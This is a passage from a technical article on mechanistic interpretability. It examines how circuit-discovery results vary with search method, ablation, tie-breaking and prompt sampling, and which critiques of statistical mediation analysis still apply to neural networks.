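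The 27.1 percent is more informative because it comes from comparing the locations of circuits of the same size. It is lower than the 38 percent for random sets of connections of the same sizes, so the searches do find something. But it includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all of which led to the same statement. Ten thousand connections are 31 percent of the network, so a circuit that large hardly locates anything. At each of the smaller sizes, with the size label put back in the statement, between 34 and 58 percent of pairs differed. Circuits small enough to be useful as explanations therefore lead to different statements more often than the 27.1 percent figure implies.

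These figures come from one author's study of one model and one task. The author also chose how to turn circuits into statements, although other definitions of the size categories gave flip rates between 70 and 77 percent. The threshold rule discarded almost none of the analyses that scored circuits by comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. It discarded 63 to 78 percent of those that used the other three scores. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 percent of the surviving analyses instead of the intended 25 percent.

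A circuit could also be kept without doing the task well. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names, to 95 percent. The 73.2 percent is therefore evidence about what current tools produce under reasonable settings, but it doesn't show that 7,561 good circuits disagree.

### Different connections for the same computation

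Circuits with different connections could still compute the answer in the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuit searches often find such circuits.

They used a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. After "A B C D … A B C", the answer is "D". They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. The task doesn't depend on how rare the words are. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

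In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models. A researcher comparing only the connections might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues tested this by separating the connections that appeared in all five conditions from those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the shared connections alone reached only about 12 percent accuracy. Adding the connections specific to one band raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. So the connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. They did nothing without the shared connections, and most of them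 appeared in only one of the three runs for their band, so they seem to be alternative ways of completing the same circuit.

In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

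Some of their evidence is weaker. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of examples. But the circuits' average accuracy was between 88 and 96 percent. Two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether they work in the same way.

Makou and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at the last word from a run on one band into a run on another. The output followed the copied state at least 94 percent of the time in the four larger models, about as often as when both runs used the same band. This shows that the state means the same thing for rare and common words. But if the state already contains the answer, the output will follow it regardless of how the model computed that answer.

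The benefit to other bands also depends on the ablation method. In the largest model, the connections benefited other bands 97 percent as much as their own under resampling, but 66 percent as much when Makou and colleagues ablated with averages, though the difference between bands was not statistically significant.

### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the multiverse study. If the searches pick different members of a set of equivalent circuits, the flip rate reflects which member each search picked and doesn't show that the analyses found different mechanisms. The two studies therefore disagree about whether the differing circuits could replace one another.

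Mahale's reply uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two circuits agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same prompts, and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. Across Mahale's circuits, agreement was 60 percent and kappa was 0.015, and kappa was below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

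That conclusion is too strong for many of the circuits. If two circuits are both right 51 percent of the time, a kappa near zero shows only that neither does the task. If both are right 95 percent of the time, kappa depends on the one prompt in twenty that each gets wrong. Two circuits could use the same method but make different mistakes because each lacks different minor connections. A low kappa does show that one circuit can't replace the other on individual prompts, which matters to someone using a circuit to explain a particular decision.

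Makou and colleagues used the same search method, ablation and threshold for all circuits in a model, whereas Mahale varied all three. Every circuit in Makou and colleagues' four larger models recovered at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, while Mahale kept circuits that barely worked. Both results could be right. Carefully repeating one analysis may find variants of one mechanism, while changing the ablation or scoring may produce circuits that behave differently.

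As Makou and colleagues' experiment with added connections suggests, a researcher could take only those of Mahale's circuits that do the task well and test whether connections found under one setting can complete a circuit found under another. If they can, the conflicting statements describe different parts of one mechanism. If they can't, at least one of the circuits may be like the three-connection circuit through head 10.7, which seems to use its method only because of the ablation.

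### Heads, connections and ties

Whether two circuits look alike also depends on what researchers compare. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75 percent of its weights to zero. The study tests the comparisons that researchers use to decide whether circuits match, but it doesn't test whether one network has many circuits, because the two models are separate networks.

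Sheng and Fu ranked the attention heads in each model's circuit and compared the top ten. A high overlap would suggest that the models rely on much the same heads, but many heads had equal scores, so the overlap depended on how ties were broken. The software broke them by the order in which it listed the heads, which tended to pick the same ones in both models, and the sets overlapped by 67 percent on examples both models got right. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 3 percent, although the circuits and scores had not changed. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 16 percent, about the same as their random baseline.

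Even the overlap between repeated searches in one model needs to be compared with a random baseline. Sheng and Fu found that groups of connections from repeated searches overlapped by 78 to 80 percent, only slightly more than the 75 to 77 percent overlap between random selections of the same size.

The same choice affects scores. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the shared core's accuracy was 85 points higher when each of its components kept all its outgoing connections, including those the search had rejected. This looser test would have made the core seem almost complete and hidden its need for other connections. In GPT-2's names circuit, however, keeping only the proposed connections raised the score, so scores from one kind of test can't simply be corrected to match the other.

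Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state what kind of circuit they extracted, how they selected and compared its parts, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance. Some of their findings were less sensitive to these choices. For example, when they compared models trained from different starting points, the circuits' ranking by size stayed the same across repeated searches.

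They also tested one claim about function directly by removing from the sparse model the components that belonged to the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99 percent. This supports the claim that the model needs those components mainly for combining rules, even if another search would have selected a somewhat different set.

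## Which criticisms survive when interventions are exact

Some criticisms of the proportion mediated arise because researchers who study people can't see everything that influences a mediator and usually can't set it to a value they choose. These criticisms should lose most of their force in a neural network, where researchers can record every activation, replace any of them and run the same prompt again. Criticisms based on arithmetic should still apply, because a ratio with a denominator near zero is unstable even if its parts are well measured. Some problems are worse in networks than in people.

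| Criticism | In a network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common causes | Mostly falls away | Researchers set the mediator instead of observing it |
| Reverse causation | Mostly falls away | Within one run, later layers can't affect earlier ones |
| Measurement error | Mostly falls away | Activations are known exactly, though what they represent is not |
| Unobservable outcomes | Mostly falls away | The same prompt can go through the network under any setting |
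| Sampling error | Shrinks | The network is deterministic, but the prompts are a sample |
| Small total effects | Survives | The ratio still divides by them |
| Opposing effects | Survives | Exact effects can still cancel |
| Interaction | Survives | One effect still has several shares |
| Choice of scale | Survives | Logits and probabilities still give different shares |
| Unnatural values | Worse | Researchers can insert activations that no prompt produces |
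| Choice of comparison | Worse | There are many ways to replace an activation |
| Selective reporting | Worse | A search can choose among thousands of mediators |
| Redundant causes | Worse | Networks often contain several routes to one result |

### Hidden common causes

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, imagines an experiment that randomly assigns some calculus students to have weekly quizzes. The quizzes raise exam grades, and the researchers want to know whether this is because students with quizzes study more. But students who love maths study more and also do other things that improve their grades. Love of maths doesn't bias the estimate of the quizzes' total effect, because random assignment makes it about equally common in both groups. It can still bias the estimated effect of studying, because the experiment didn't randomly assign study hours.

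The error also biases the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose Alexa has quizzes, Siri doesn't, and both studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that much without quizzes to push her, so she probably loves maths more and will probably get the better grade. Among students with equal hours, having quizzes therefore predicts a lower grade, even though quizzes help. A regression that adjusts for hours compares students in this way, so it underestimates the direct effect and overestimates the proportion mediated.

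The error can be as large as the whole effect. Suppose quizzes add four hours of study and four points to the grade, but studying has no effect on the grade. Love of maths has a standard deviation of 1, and each unit adds one hour and two points. Other differences between students, also with a standard deviation of one hour, affect only the hours. Within each group, a student who studies one hour more has on average half a unit more love of maths, and so scores one point higher. The regression estimate is therefore one point per hour, so the four extra hours appear to account for all four points, or 100 percent of the effect, when the true proportion is zero. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without removing the error. Simonsohn got the same result in simulated data.

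Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warned psychologists that even experiments can't overcome some threats to conclusions about mediators. Common causes of the mediator and the outcome were already a known problem. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, trace the problem to a 1981 paper by Judd and Kenny, which researchers cite much less than Baron and Kenny's 1986 paper. Loeys and colleagues add that very few applied studies control for such causes or discuss whether there are any.

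Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state the necessary assumption formally and call it sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

- Among people with the same measured background, the treatment is as good as random.
- Among people with the same background and the same treatment, the mediator is as good as random.

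An experimenter can guarantee the first part by randomising the treatment, but that guarantee does not extend to the mediator. In an experiment that Imai and colleagues reanalyse, 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order report made students consider public order more important and lowered their average tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.34). Political ideology might affect both attitudes, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. This would make concern for order seem to reduce tolerance less than it does, so a hidden common cause can also conceal mediation.

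Measuring the common cause doesn't always solve the problem. If quizzes also make students more confident, and confidence raises both study hours and grades, the treatment affects the common cause. Under sequential ignorability, researchers cannot adjust for such a variable. They need a further assumption, such as no interaction between the treatment and the mediator.

Researchers can't tell from the data whether sequential ignorability holds, so Imai and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The assumption implies that ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome, is zero. They recalculate the indirect effect for other values of ρ. In the quiz example, if other influences on the grade have a standard deviation of two points, the indirect effect falls to zero at ρ = 0.5. Researchers can then discuss whether hidden causes strong enough to produce that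 correlation are plausible.

In a network, an earlier component that feeds both the mediator and the output is a confounder, like love of maths. Almost every mediator has many such components before it, so estimating its effect from differences between prompts would be hopeless. But when researchers replace the mediator's activation, the prompt and all the earlier components stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the replacement. Choosing components by correlation, as researchers did with the 16 truthfulness heads in Alpaca-7B, doesn't have this protection because it involves no intervention.

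Exact interventions also remove one reason for requiring a clear total effect before looking for mediation. According to Loeys and colleagues, some researchers keep this requirement because hidden common causes can't bias the total effect in a randomised experiment. In a network, the direct and indirect effects are still worth examining when the total effect is near zero, although there is good reason not to divide by it.

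A version of the problem remains if a component carries several variables, because replacing its whole activation changes all of them and the experiment can't show which one mattered. In the names task, reversing only the position signal in the S-inhibition heads had about two thirds of the effect of reversing both the position and name signals. A researcher who replaced the heads' whole output and attributed the effect to the name signal would overstate that signal's role.

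### Reverse causation and measurement error

A student who does well in an early test may study more because of it, so grades can affect study hours as well as the reverse. This kind of feedback can't happen within one run of a transformer, because every component receives input only from earlier layers. But when a model writes a longer text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. An answer can then affect later activations, so a researcher has to specify which word the mediator comes before.

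Random error in measuring a mediator usually makes mediation look smaller than it is. In the version of the tutoring example without an interaction, the proportion mediated was 12/16, or 75 percent. Suppose the researcher asks pupils how long they studied, and random error accounts for half of the variation in their answers within each group. The estimated effect of an hour of study falls from 3 marks to 1.5. The indirect effect falls to 6 marks, the direct effect rises to 10, and the proportion mediated falls to 37.5 percent. With two related mediators, measuring one poorly can cause part of its effect to be attributed to the other. This is one way measurement error can produce spurious mediation, a risk Simonsohn also mentions.

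Researchers know a network's activations exactly, apart from rounding, but they have to estimate what an activation represents. If they use a sparse autoencoder, its features add up only approximately to the original activation, and the difference is the reconstruction error. Suppose changing the prompt moves the logit difference by 4 in the original network, but by only 3 when a researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction. The features together then account for 75 percent of the effect, and the remaining 25 percent has no label. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, adds that an autoencoder may not work properly on a model that someone has since retrained, pruned or edited.

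### Outcomes that nobody can observe in people

The natural direct effect of a tutor depends on the mark a pupil would get if they had a tutor but studied for as long as they would have without one. Imai and colleagues point out that this mark is unobservable by definition. If study time has ten possible values, each pupil has 20 potential marks, ten with a tutor and ten without, and researchers observe only one. Some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing conclusions about quantities nobody can observe, while others consider them important for science and policy.

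In a network, researchers can observe the missing counterfactual outcome by running the model again. They can then calculate the exact effect for each pair of prompts, rather than only an average that depends on assumptions about what people would have done under other conditions.

Studies of people also assume that a mediator has the same effect however it got its value. A pupil who is forced to study for six hours may learn less than one who chooses to. In a network, later components receive only numbers, so an inserted activation has exactly the effect it would have if the network had produced it alongside the same other activations. But the network might never produce that combination.

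### Prompts as a sample

Running GPT-2 small twice on the same prompt gives the same result, without the random variation that makes people hard to study. But a claim about how the model chooses between names covers far more sentences than anyone tests, and a component's effect can differ between sentences.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as estimating averages from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of replacing each connection in GPT-2 small on the names and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation based on slopes, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

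These figures describe how much individual prompts differ, and the average over many prompts is much more certain. The standard error of an average, as a fraction of the average, is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, this error is 5 percent for the exact effects and 10 percent for a connection whose coefficient is 1. This is precise enough to identify a strong connection, but not to decide which of two nearly equal connections belongs in the circuit.

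Méloux and colleagues tested how much this changes the circuits by repeating the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

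| Source of new prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their connections at an overlap of 0.561, and about 88 percent at 0.790. The bootstrap result is surprisingly low, given that the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37 percent of them, so the bootstrap may exaggerate the instability of a search that keeps or drops connections at a cut-off. The paraphrase results aren't fully comparable with the others either, because they leave out subject-verb agreement.

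The choice of method also affected which circuit was found. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, seven variants of the search gave Greater-Than circuits whose overlap with a typical one was as low as 0.086. The circuit with the lowest overlap had ten connections, the typical one had 28, and they shared three. For the names task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared one. But the names circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how much good circuits would differ.

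Méloux and colleagues do not treat this instability as proof that the model has many equally valid circuits. Some of it could come from limited data or from the approximation, and better methods could reduce it. By contrast, a network with several perfect circuits would still have them even if researchers tested every possible prompt.

### An interval for a faithfulness score

A score such as 87 percent should come with an interval that shows how much it depends on the choice of prompts. For a given circuit, researchers can calculate one as follows:

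1. Choose the circuit with one set of prompts and draw a separate set to test it.
2. For each test prompt, record the scores of the circuit, the full model and the stripped network.
3. Resample the test prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's three scores together.
4. Calculate the ratio of the average effects, repeat the resampling many times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

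Suppose the score is 87 percent and the full model's average effect is 3.5 logits. Suppose also that the difference between the circuit's effect and 87 percent of the full model's effect has a standard deviation of 1.4 logits across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the score is about 1.4/(3.5 × 10), or 4 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 95 percent. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from about 86 to 88 percent. Researchers can often generate that many prompts in minutes, whereas recruiting 10,000 patients takes years. If the total effect could be zero, Fieller's method is safer than the bootstrap, for the same reason as in studies of people.

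Researchers should resample the units their claim generalizes over. The names task has 15 sentence templates, and 10,000 prompts built from them give little evidence about how the circuit would handle a new template. For a claim about sentences in general, researchers should resample whole templates, which would usually give a wider interval.

Repeating a run on the same prompt gives no variation from which to calculate an interval. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C and measured how the number of each letter changed the model's preference between two words. They searched for the attention heads responsible and compared their search with a simpler one, allowing each to choose eight heads. Their search scored higher by 0.006, 0.030, 0.031 and 0.039 for four orderings of the letters.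 Each of the first three orderings always gave the same sequence, so only the fourth, which was random, had an interval, from 0.015 to 0.065.

An interval for a fixed circuit doesn't show whether the search would find the same circuit again. Researchers have to repeat the whole search on each resampled dataset to test that. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 repetitions and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. None of the averages in their table reaches that level.

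Significance tests need enough prompts too. In the three strict tests that the names circuit failed, Shi and colleagues assume that the circuit has the desired property and look for evidence against it. With very few prompts, a poor circuit could pass some of these tests, just as a small study can seem to show full mediation.

### Arithmetic that exact measurement doesn't change

The ratio is unstable in a network when the total effect is small, for the same reason that the survey of pollutants and liver enzymes gave 38 percent by one calculation and 174 percent by another. Opposing effects pushed an agent step's share to 133 percent even though the simulated effects were accurate to several decimal places. Because the components of an AND gate interact, each one's share is 0 percent when researchers restore it alone and 100 percent when they ablate it alone. One component's share also changed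 with the scale, from 75 percent in logits to 94 or 52 percent in probabilities.

Li and colleagues prove a bound, with the total effect in its denominator, on the scores they use to choose heads. In their experiment, the total effect was 0.24 logits when all the Bs came first and 3.18 when the letters were in random order. An error of 0.1 logits could therefore change a score by up to 42 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second.

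### Activations the network would never produce

An experimenter can't ask people to study for a negative number of hours, but researchers can set a network's activations to any value and easily create a state that no prompt would produce. Miller and colleagues note that replacing activations with zeros, or adding random noise to the input, can take a model far outside its normal range, while using averages or resampled values keeps it closer.

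Even an average can be a value that the model never produces. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle and average to its centre. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and a later component adds the sum of the two squared activations to a logit. This sum is 1 on every prompt but 0 at the centre. Replacing the activations with their average therefore removes a constant contribution, which mean ablation is supposed to preserve.

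Resampling solves this problem if researchers replace both neurons' activations together. But if the activations are (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, replacing only the first gives (0, 0), the centre again. These two values occur naturally, but not together. A circuit test replaces many activations and leaves others alone, so it can create many such combinations.

The result of such an experiment is still a fact about the network, but it may show little about how the network handles ordinary prompts. Mueller concedes that replacing an activation with an average, or with a value from an unrelated prompt, is not fully principled, but he considers it a practical way to show that an output depends on a component.

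Researchers also must choose among many replacement values. Drug trials involve a similar choice, because a drug's effect depends on whether the comparison group receives a placebo or an older drug. Doctors usually have a practical reason for their choice, but an interpretability researcher may just use a software library's default. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices, including which tokens to ablate and whether to replace whole components or the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

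The strength of an intervention can matter as well as its type. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, both the circuits and their error changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Because the network isn't linear, results from a small disturbance may not hold for a large one. The researchers therefore recommend repeating a search at several strengths to see whether a connection belongs to the circuit at all of them.

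### Mediators picked from thousands of candidates

Researchers who study people usually have a theoretical reason for choosing a mediator before they see the results. Imai and colleagues give the example of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their child against flu. A virologist would study antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might study the consent form, because reading about the risks could discourage parents from returning for the second dose.

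A circuit search compares every head or connection and keeps those with the largest measured effects, so some will be selected partly because chance inflated their estimates. Suppose 1,000 components have effects that vary from prompt to prompt but average zero, and a researcher estimates each component's share with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest estimate will typically be about 6.5 percent. The same component's expected share on fresh prompts is zero, so re-estimating it on a separate test set removes the bias.

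For the attribution scores they use to rank heads, Li and colleagues show how much data a search needs. With probability 1 − δ, the largest error among H candidates is at most

ν × √[2 ln(2H/δ) / n]

Here n is the number of independent pairs of prompts and ν describes how much a score varies between pairs. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, because that number appears inside a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, increasing the number of candidates from one to 384, the number of heads in Pythia-410M, raises the bound by about 60 percent. With 32,491 candidates, the number of connections in GPT-2 small, the bound is roughly twice its value for one candidate, and using about four times as many prompts would bring it back to that value.

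However, the ranking is guaranteed only if the last candidate on the shortlist outscores the next one by more than twice this error. If many candidates have nearly equal scores, even the largest practical number of prompts may not be enough. Near-ties are therefore harder to overcome than a large number of candidates, and they could explain why circuits change so much between bootstrap samples even when the strongest connections are clear.

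Significance tests also have to account for the number of tests run. When Shi and colleagues test many connections for redundancy, they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 connections, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This limits false positives but makes real redundancy harder to detect.

A harder check is to test the selected components on a task that was not used to select them. Li and colleagues took eight heads chosen using only sequences of letters and ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports in English. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Heads selected by chance would be unlikely to pass this test, but passing it shows only that the heads matter to both tasks, not that they do the same thing in each.

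### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Most circuit methods treat a component as a cause if changing it changes the output. Mueller argues that this test misses some causes even when researchers can carry out the change perfectly. In one of his examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, so testing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it.

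The two components of an OR gate are redundant in the same way. Backup heads in the names circuit are a related case that philosophers call preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. Researchers can find a backup by ablating the main component and looking for what takes over. When the causes are simultaneous, as in the OR gate, ablating either one alone has no effect, so researchers have no obvious place to start.

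Testing components in groups would help, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and its connections form about 528 million pairs. Mueller suggests adding components to a set one at a time, as some searches already do. Mueller also suggests activating components as well as ablating them, because activating one component of an OR gate can reveal an effect that ablating it misses.

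Chains of causes create another difficulty, because each event can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a network component can strongly affect the next step but barely affect the output. A search that measures only the output would leave that component out, and the resulting circuit would not explain how the next step arose.

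Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit that Pythia-70m uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led to it. When he repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, he found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers inside citations, which may have appeared only because many prompts contained citations. Including every such step would make a circuit too large to understand, so he recommends keeping some and using varied prompts to filter out the incidental ones.

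Mueller argues that the components missed in a fast search aren't random, which makes missing even a few harder to accept in exchange for speed. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically hide those kinds, and researchers will get a distorted picture of what the network does.

Mueller also acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of components that push towards the same answer usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues have since reported in GPT-2 small fit his description, but some could be backups that take over only after the ablation. Mueller proposes building small networks with known redundant causes to check whether a search finds them all.
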